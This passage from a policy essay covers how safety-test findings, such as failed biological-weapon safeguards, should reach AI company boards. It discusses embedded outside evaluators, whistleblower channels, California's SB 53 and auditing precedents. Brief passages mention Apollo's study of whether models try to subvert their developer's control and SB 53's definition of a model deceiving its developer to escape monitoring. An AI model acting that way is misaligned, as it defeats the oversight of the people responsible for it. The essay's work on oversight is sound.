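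Disputes between an assessor and management should go to the board whether they concern the assessor's conclusions or the access needed to reach them, since a company can avoid an unfavorable conclusion by withholding data. A few days' delay before escalation lets the two sides settle misunderstandings.

### A sample clause and a borderline result

The following clause covers one kind of finding, failures of the safeguards against biological weapons. It specifies what the committee receives but not what the committee must then do.

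> 1. A tester must notify the secretary of the safety committee within 48 hours of recording an answer that the test's written standard counts as harmful help with a biological weapon, if (a) a person obtained it by a method that the committee has not heard about, or (b) it came from an automated run with a higher failure rate than the committee last saw.
> 2. The 48 hours begin when the tester records the answer. Repeating the test or disputing what the result means does not extend the deadline.
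> 3. A result qualifies if the tester, the head of safety or an outside assessor believes that it may.
> 4. The notice must include the tester's unedited record. Management may attach comments.
> 5. If a required test is still incomplete ten days before a planned release, the head of safety must notify the secretary within 48 hours.

Suppose a tester tries a new wording forty times on Monday. The model refuses thirty-nine times and once gives an answer that is accurate but leaves out several details. Two reviewers disagree about whether the written standard covers that answer. On Tuesday the tester repeats the forty attempts, and the model refuses every time. Her team leader wants to record Monday's answer as a fluke and move on.

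He could do that under a rule that covered "confirmed serious failures". Under the sample clause, however, the result qualifies because the tester believes it may, and the deadline still applies despite the clean repeat. The secretary receives the notice by Wednesday, with the tester's log and the team leader's comment attached.

A clean repeat is weak evidence that the safeguard holds, which supports sending the finding. If the new wording worked on average once in forty attempts, the chance of forty refusals in a row would still be about 36% (0.975^40). The committee could ask for 400 more attempts, which would almost certainly find more failures if the true rate were one in forty. It could also conclude that the answer was too incomplete to help anyone, in which case the directors would have read one unnecessary page.

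The clause also excludes findings the committee already knows about. If the tester finds a week later that a slight variation on the same wording works, she can add it to the log, because the committee already knows about the method. No notice is due if an automated run of 50,000 attempts produces 50 failures and the committee has already seen a failure rate of one in a thousand.

Paragraph 3 relies on the tester being willing to disagree with her team leader. Some testers will not be, so a company needs more than one route to the committee.

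### Executives, risk officers and auditors

The chief executive usually delivers findings to the board. He sees the whole company, can order a repair the same day, and can tell directors what a delay would cost. But he also wants the launch to succeed, and the board has few ways to notice what he leaves out, which was reportedly the complaint of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. The sample clause therefore lets management comment on a finding but not decide whether it goes to the board.

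A chief risk officer or head of safety is closer to the evidence, and can report an urgent result within hours if they have a direct line to a board committee, as American rules require at large banks. That line is less useful if the officer took part in the decision that the result calls into question. At Anthropic, as of late 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether to go ahead. If an officer in that position approves a launch and later has to report a failed safeguard, they are reporting on their own judgment.

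Internal auditors avoid this problem because they take no part in running the business. Schuett proposes several checks that a risk officer cannot credibly carry out. Auditors could examine how the company chooses which tests to run and notice any it leaves out. They could attend the meetings where staff interpret results and challenge readings that look too convenient. They could also interview employees and read internal documents to check whether the company follows its safety framework in substance. Schuett thinks this last check matters because a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has an incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

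Schuett also concedes three limits. Audits slow a company down. Senior management can capture the auditors, who then become as reluctant as anyone else to bring bad news. The benefits also depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice, a serious limit in AI because few auditors could assess a test for deceptive behaviour. Other researchers have linked internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger controls, but they studied ordinary companies, where auditors have established standards to check against. When Schuett wrote, the leading AI developers did not appear to have an internal audit function, though he noted that they might have had one without publishing it.

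An auditor is also too slow to carry a single urgent finding. Audit is better suited to checking whether the escalation rule works. Every quarter, an auditor could sample fifty failures from the test logs, identify those that met the trigger, and check whether the committee received them. If the committee had received nine out of ten, the directors could estimate that about a tenth of the findings that should reach them did not.

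The EU's code of practice asks for a similar division of labour. It concerns what European law calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to assign four responsibilities clearly:

- A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages these risks.
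- The executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their own work creates.
- At least one other senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the overseeing body assurance that the arrangements are adequate, with help from outside assessors where appropriate.

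A company that follows this pattern can presume it has met the commitment, but it may divide the work differently if its structure calls for that. Signatories also promise to give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information, and to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by setting incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, giving safety staff enough independence to judge without bias, and not retaliating against those who raise concerns.

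The code gives much less detail about the information passed between these people. It does not list findings that must reach the board or set a deadline for delivering them. A developer could assign all four responsibilities correctly and still report "four failures out of forty" only in an appendix.

### Outside assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He cited the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12.

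Anthropic began with METR in October. It gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from what they publish, but it cannot veto publication, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

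Earlier reviews gave the company more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review of automated research, METR saw extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether a redaction had removed anything its findings depended on.

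OpenAI's four pilots, announced in November, have narrower terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the one with Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). They can also review some of OpenAI's alignment tests and safety documentation. Transluce writes that this is "not comparable" to an employee's access. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it pays for computing but not for their work.

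Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

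Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may not publish what it learned in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

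These terms are looser than those OpenAI used a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts under which testers had to submit any publication for written approval and treat what they learned from unreleased models as the company's confidential information.

Critics say the assessors can see too little and depend too much on the companies. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups at OpenAI seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes the route largely unusable for employees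 who fear their managers, and those employees may have the most to report.

The complaint about dependence applies to both companies. Before METR's team arrived at Anthropic, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. He wrote that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Accountants with comparable ties would probably have to decline the work.

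Financial ties between a company and its evaluator are a further difficulty. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product.

The companies have reasons for some of these limits. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Its solution is to have evaluators see the private evidence and publish their reasoning. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding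 them. Stanciuc writes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money but is paying directly because neither exists. OpenAI also cited the lack of standards in its response to NPR. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and said that they can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list.

A company can fairly redact a public report to protect its secrets, but secrecy is a poor reason to keep anything from the directors, who already owe the company confidentiality. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, for example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings without redactions. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the committee's members may be the only readers of those results outside management.

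Transluce can also take disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and finally to the committee directly if necessary. This gives an outside assessor a route to directors, but only for disputes about the terms of the work. The findings arrive with the report, and Transluce's published terms include no faster route for a dangerous result found in the first week. Nor do the terms require the committee to reply. Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such assessments "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

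METR influences Anthropic mainly by publishing its reviews. Directors can read a published review like anyone else, but it may reach them after the decision it concerns. For example, METR published its view of the July models in November.

Boards could fix part of this without waiting for industry standards. The committee, instead of management, could sign the assessors' contract, approve the fee and have sole power to end the work early. That would not meet Gyges's standard, since the company could still decline to renew the contract, but a manager who disliked a finding could no longer dismiss the people who made it. The contract could also put assessors under the same 48-hour rule as employees and let them tell the committee what staff had said without waiting for the company to attest to it.

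### Hearing the messenger

Because a written notice is easy to misread, the committee should also be able to question the person who wrote it without executives in the room. These private sessions work best when they are on the agenda of every regular meeting. If directors hold them only when something is wrong, asking for one amounts to an accusation, and a cautious safety officer will not ask.

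In the session, directors can ask the presenter questions that the papers do not cover, such as "Did anyone ask you to change the report?", "Which tests did you want to run but couldn't?" and "Would you release this model?" Management should then have a chance to respond, because the presenter may be mistaken or may be using a safety argument to win an unrelated dispute. The minutes should record that the session took place and what the committee asked for afterwards.

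A private conversation offers little protection if the chief executive can dismiss the person who raised the concern afterwards. The committee can reduce that risk by approving the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of safety and the head of internal audit. It can also require its consent before the company dismisses anyone who has sent it a notice in the past year. The committee needs to decide these cases quickly and on evidence, so that the company can still remove employees who perform poorly.

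Bonuses also matter, because a head of safety who earns more when a model ships on time loses money if a finding delays it. Shares create a weaker version of this problem, which is harder to avoid at companies that pay staff much of their income in stock. Anthropic sets a stricter standard for its outside evaluators, saying they should own no equity in the company they assess.

Even an honest messenger may fail to inform directors who can't follow the evidence. In the borderline case above, the committee has to understand that a clean repeat of forty attempts proves little. Management can explain this, but it wants to launch, so the directors need their own technical advice.

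A board can appoint a director who knows the field. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to its board. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum. An agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the corporation's board, and the appointment brought the number of such directors to two out of eleven. A director who can read a test log makes it harder to mislead the committee with a summary. But the other directors may leave the subject to that director, who may have only the company's data to work from.

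A committee with its own budget can also hire an adviser who answers to it alone. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, it asked outside experts to review how it had estimated the worst the model could do. They recommended changes, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. A committee's adviser could review a disputed safety finding in the same way, without repeating the company's tests, but the company should give the directors its reasons for rejecting any recommendations before they decide whether to launch.

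## Reporting channels for employees whose warnings are ignored

An escalation rule covers only the kinds of findings its drafters anticipated, and it works only if managers follow it. An employee who has a different concern, or whose managers have suppressed her warning, needs a separate way to reach the directors and some assurance that she will keep her job. The law treats employees who use such a channel as whistleblowers, even if they report only within the company.

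### An internal channel, step by step

Suppose the launch is eight days away and the team leader in the earlier example tells the tester to drop the matter. A good channel would handle her complaint as follows.

1. She fills in a form on a website that an outside firm operates. The form asks what she saw, where the evidence is, whom she has told, and whether the company is about to do something it could not easily reverse. Because she answers "launch in eight days", the firm treats the report as urgent.
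2. The firm gives her a case number and a mailbox, so that an investigator can question her without learning her name. This protects her less than it seems to, because perhaps six people worked on that test. The company should therefore forbid attempts to identify reporters, and the investigator should request the logs of several tests, not only hers.
3. The investigator must work outside the chain of command of everyone who made or approved the disputed decision. Internal audit could investigate a team leader. If the chief executive accepted the risk, all the staff ultimately work for the person under scrutiny, and the board's safety committee should hire an outside lawyer and a technical expert.
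4. The investigator acknowledges the report within a day and then updates the tester on a fixed schedule. The updates also improve the investigation, since she knows the test better than the investigator does and can correct mistakes.
5. The firm sends the original report to the committee's secretary when it sends it to the investigator. If directors had to wait for the investigator's conclusions, a slow investigation would have the same effect as a manager sitting on the finding.
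6. The firm leaves anyone the tester accuses off the distribution list. It should also leave off whoever made the disputed decision, even if she accuses nobody. If she accuses the committee's own members, the report goes to the remaining independent directors.
7. The form lists, on its first page, the regulators she may contact, and explains that she need not wait for the company to finish.

Some people who use a reporting channel will be mistaken, and a few will be pursuing a grudge. The investigator can close weak cases quickly, and anyone accused should have a chance to respond before the committee draws conclusions. Complaints about pay or a rude manager can go to the personnel department, and the directors need only be told how many there were.

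These steps get the report to the board but don't oblige it to do anything. A company can also require a response, for example by giving the committee five days to answer an urgent report in writing.

### From "Right to Warn" to company policies

The demand for a route to the board became public in 2024. That year Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws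 did not help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments. The second was a process for raising concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, with anonymity that employees could verify. The others were to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to support open debate, and not to punish employees who go public after other routes have failed.

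Companies met some of these demands. OpenAI published a "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024. Its *Preparedness Framework* directs employees who suspect a breach of the framework to that policy, and promises an investigation. Anthropic's safety framework of October 2024 let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and directed complaints about that officer to one or more directors. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage employees from raising safety concerns publicly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

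Under Anthropic's arrangement, employees' reports still reached the board through a manager. The officer who received them was also one of the two people who decided whether to go ahead with a model. He was to update the board regularly on "substantial" cases of noncompliance, so directors would hear about the cases he considered substantial. The 2024 signatories had wanted employees to be able to reach the board without a manager first judging their concerns.

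### What California's SB 53 requires

California turned part of the demand into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

The law's ban on retaliation applies to every "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

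The California act gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury or loss, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

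It is unclear how many people this covers. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, a court could include everyone who works on information security or only the specialists in catastrophic risk. The act does not protect outside evaluators or contractors, although AI companies often hire contractors to attack and test models. Early drafts were broader and covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, consider the protections inadequate as written but think the state could largely make up for this by interpreting them generously.

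**Which disclosures.** A covered employee may report either of two things, if she has reasonable cause to believe it:

- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken the act's rules on frameworks, incident reports and honest statements about risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. LawAI points out that the definition excludes a danger to 49 people and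 a model that would kill hundreds in separate incidents. It also excludes any cyberattack directed by a human, regardless of size.

Employees who are not covered can still rely on an older California law, which protects anyone who reports a suspected legal violation, now including a violation of SB 53, to the government or to a suitable person inside the company. Suppose a product manager with no safety duties sees that the biological-weapons safeguard failed in four of forty attempts. She is probably not protected if she reports only that the model is dangerous, but she is protected if she reports that the company published a materially false statement about the safeguard. The tester, whose job is to assess such risks, can be protected for reporting the danger itself.

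The act protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not mention journalists, independent safety organisations or directors, although a director would probably count as a person with authority over the employee.

The whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a large developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports and to update the reporter monthly on the investigation and the company's actions. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, this requirement does not apply to that person.

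This is mandatory escalation followed by a briefing. Management cannot withhold a report from the directors because it seems trivial or awkward. But the directors do not have to discuss it, vote on it or reply, and the company does not have to pause anything while they read it. The monthly updates put slightly more pressure on the company because it must tell the employee who made the report what action it has taken, but it can truthfully say that it has taken none.

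Quarterly reporting is also too slow for warnings about a release. Read literally, the rule lets a company share its reports with the board on October 1 and not again until March 31, because those dates fall in consecutive quarters. A warning that arrived on October 2 could then take almost six months to reach the board. The act sets only a minimum, so a company can forward urgent reports the same day.

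The exclusion of accused people may not apply to a safety finding, because the tester can write that a safeguard is failing without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The company must then share her report with its officers, presumably including the chief executive who decided to accept the risk. The act also leaves open who investigates the report, so the head of the team that built the safeguard could do it.

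Quarterly sharing shows directors only the concerns that employees were willing to file, so LawAI is too generous in writing that it gives the board an accurate overview of employees' concerns. But the sharing does make it harder for directors to say they never knew. A specific, dated report that the company delivered to them is the kind of document the Delaware court accepted as a red flag in the Regions case.

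LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause for their belief to be protected from retaliation under the same section. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly founded worry, and whose name then leaks, may have used the channel correctly and still have no retaliation claim under that section.

An employee who sues her company for retaliation must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. She can ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend such an order. If she wins, the court may make the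 company pay her lawyers' fees.

California's Labor Commissioner can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for a violation of the whistleblower rules, while other violations of the act can cost a large developer up to $1 million each. A $10,000 fine is unlikely to deter a company with over $500 million in revenue, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

It is also unclear what happens to a report once it reaches the state. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the employee reports the office has reviewed, which will give outsiders their first chance to see whether anyone uses the channel.

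### Europe and Congress

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The European AI Office, which enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online form for such reports in November 2025. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

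| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Safety staff who report dangers; all employees who report violations | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and directors, among others | Employees; the amendment adds contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and legal violations | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, now including the AI Act | Legal violations and "substantial and specific" dangers |
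| Internal channel | Anonymous, at large developers | Confidential, at employers with 50 or more workers | Not required |
| News for the reporter | Monthly | Acknowledgement within seven days, feedback within three months after that | Not required |
| Delivery to directors | Quarterly | Not required | Not required |
| Decision by directors | Not required | Not required | Not required |

LawAI notes that the European rules, unlike SB 53, also protect a whistleblower's relatives. This would matter in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The European rules also protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger.

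However, the directive covers breaches of law, not dangers as such. This limit may matter less for the largest models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who thinks her company is neglecting a serious danger can therefore usually describe it as a suspected breach. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it is most useful to staff in places such as Dublin and would probably do little for a tester employed in San Francisco.

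The proposed federal act would fill the gap the 2024 signatories complained about. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, give the example of an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current federal law would have protected that employee, since its rules for private companies mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. The "substantial and specific danger" test has applied to federal government employees for decades, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe first. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration.

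The bill was still pending in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill offered its best chance of reaching a vote. A draft of broader legislation, the Great American AI Act, also had whistleblower terms. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month. By early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals for a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

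None of these laws would guarantee an employee an answer from the board. Even the proposed federal act would only limit how a company may treat her after she reports a concern.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which was examining the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed them and whether they broke any rule.

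OpenAI first accused the dismissed employees of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not disclose the specifics or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

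The employees describe the reasons differently:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.
- Balesni said the company told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on a commitment between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and he says that he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
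- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

On October 8 the three published their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and colleagues denied leaking information to *The Information*, a news site that had reported on the Astra model, and argued that the article had damaged their work. They wrote that they had also heard of allegations about a shared "board-level memo", but that nobody had raised the matter with them. They also said that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while they worked on it.

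At the end of the letter, the three recommended that the company keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and reaffirm publicly that employees may raise concerns inside and outside the company. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess" where the limits are.

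OpenAI, rather than the committee, replied publicly the next day. It wrote on X that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called the conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns, according to the CNBC report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

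Some outsiders were dissatisfied. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, pointed out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with independent evaluators. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). OpenAI included METR in the embedded assessments it announced in November, so one of the employees' fears did not come true.

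There is too little public evidence to tell who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the employees are describing their own conduct. Both accounts may be partly true, since someone can do valuable safety work and still mishandle a confidential document. A company has to be able to enforce its confidentiality rules, including against safety staff.

SB 53 might not have helped the three even if their account is accurate. It does not protect disclosures to organisations such as METR, so an employee dismissed for talking to METR would have to show that a separate, protected report contributed to the dismissal. The 2024 signatories had asked for a protected way to raise concerns with independent experts, but neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's published procedures gave employees a clear one.

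OpenAI's committee could still have found out more than the public can. It could have asked for the investigation file, spoken to the three without executives present, and told staff whether it was satisfied with the process. If the committee had to approve dismissals of safety staff, it would do this beforehand, and the other safety employees would have more reason to believe the explanation than if it came only from the executives who made the decision.

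The same problem arose in January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any connection with her objections. She denied the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that coworkers draw their own conclusions.

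### What research finds about hotlines and retaliation

Most of the systematic evidence comes from ordinary companies. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied listed American companies using records from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other companies. After allowing for other differences, they found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and had smaller settlements and government fines.

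Stubben and Welch studied about 1.2 million reports at 936 companies and summarized the research in *Harvard Business Review* in 2018. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of a company's internal reporting system (roughly the gap between an average company and one that ranks above five-sixths of the others) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the next three years.

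A company with more complaints may have less wrongdoing, because the number of reports also depends on how willing employees are to speak. If one company has 100 problems and employees report a tenth of them, its directors see ten reports. If another has 40 problems and employees report half, its directors see twenty. The second company looks worse if judged by the number of reports, although it has fewer problems and its directors know about more of them.

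Stubben and Welch did not run an experiment, so they could not show that the reports caused the better results. Companies with honest managers may receive more reports and face fewer lawsuits. Most reports to such hotlines concern familiar matters, such as harassment or false expense claims, where an investigator knows what a violation looks like. A worry that a model might deceive its monitors is harder to verify, and a catastrophe is too rare to show up in lawsuit figures. The study is decent evidence that a high number of reports is not a bad sign, but weaker evidence that a reporting channel would prevent an AI disaster.

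A safety committee should be suspicious if a reporting channel receives no reports in a year. The company may have no problems, or employees may not trust the channel. The committee can find out which by running an anonymous survey that asks employees whether they saw something worth reporting, whether they reported it, and, if not, why.

Fear of retaliation is a common reason for silence, and the available figures suggest that the fear is often justified. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases exposed by a named employee, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their responsibilities. These employees had exposed major scandals under their own names, so the figure probably overstates the risk for someone who files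 a routine internal report.

Surveys cover more ordinary cases but depend on employees' judgment of what counts as retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit, found in its 2021 survey that 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Workplaces are unlikely to have changed that much in a few years, so some of the rise may come from how the survey measured retaliation, but even a 44% rate would discourage a cautious employee from reporting.

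A board can collect better evidence about its own company by having an auditor review, every six months, what happened to employees in the two years after they raised concerns under their own names. The auditor would compare their pay, promotions, transfers and departures with those of similar colleagues. Managers can explain away a single dismissal or missed promotion, but they would find it harder to explain why seven of ten employees who raised concerns had left when only two of ten similar colleagues had. With numbers this small, the difference could still be partly chance, so the committee would need to read the individual files before accusing anyone.

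## Mandatory escalation in auditing, banking and nuclear power

American law specifies who must hear warnings from people in certain jobs, though not yet from AI safety staff. These rules cover an auditor who finds a likely crime, a lawyer who sees evidence of fraud, a bank's chief risk officer and an engineer at a nuclear supplier. Some also specify what happens if the recipient does nothing. The oldest dates from 1977, so there is a record of how people behave under them.

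### Auditors who find a crime

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts. In 1995 Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act, which tells the firm what to do if it comes across a possible illegal act, meaning a breach of any law and not only of accounting rules. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78j–1*, sets out this sequence:

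1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act has probably occurred and how it could affect the accounts.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management "as soon as practicable" and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The auditor waits to see what the company does. It must report its conclusions directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, nobody has taken timely and appropriate action, and the failure would probably force the auditor to depart from its standard report or resign.
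4. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. The auditor may resign instead of continuing the audit, but it must still send the report.

Directors who receive the formal report therefore cannot keep the matter inside the company by staying silent. The rule is closer to a required response than an automatic hold, because it involves a regulator if no response comes but doesn't stop the company from doing anything.

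The law also bars private lawsuits over what an auditor concludes in its report to the SEC, and the SEC can fine an audit firm that wilfully fails to send one. By contrast, an AI tester usually takes a greater risk by going over her team leader's head than by staying silent.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, later strengthened the auditor's position. It made a listed company's audit committee responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling the auditor's disagreements with management over financial reporting. The auditor must also tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it discussed with management and which one it prefers. An AI company could apply a similar rule to its outside assessors. If a report called a safeguard "robust under most conditions" but the assessor had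 preferred "failed in four attempts out of forty", the report would have to include the assessor's preferred wording.

The third step is the weak point because the strict deadlines start only after the auditor decides that the company's response was inadequate. If the auditor accepts a promise to fix things later, the deadlines never start.

Few reports reach the SEC. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, counted only 29 between January 1996 and May 2003. The SEC had taken action against eight of the companies and was still investigating ten. It closed the other eleven cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had gone out of business or corrected the problem. In SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025), the agency wrote that it still receives fewer than ten reports a year.

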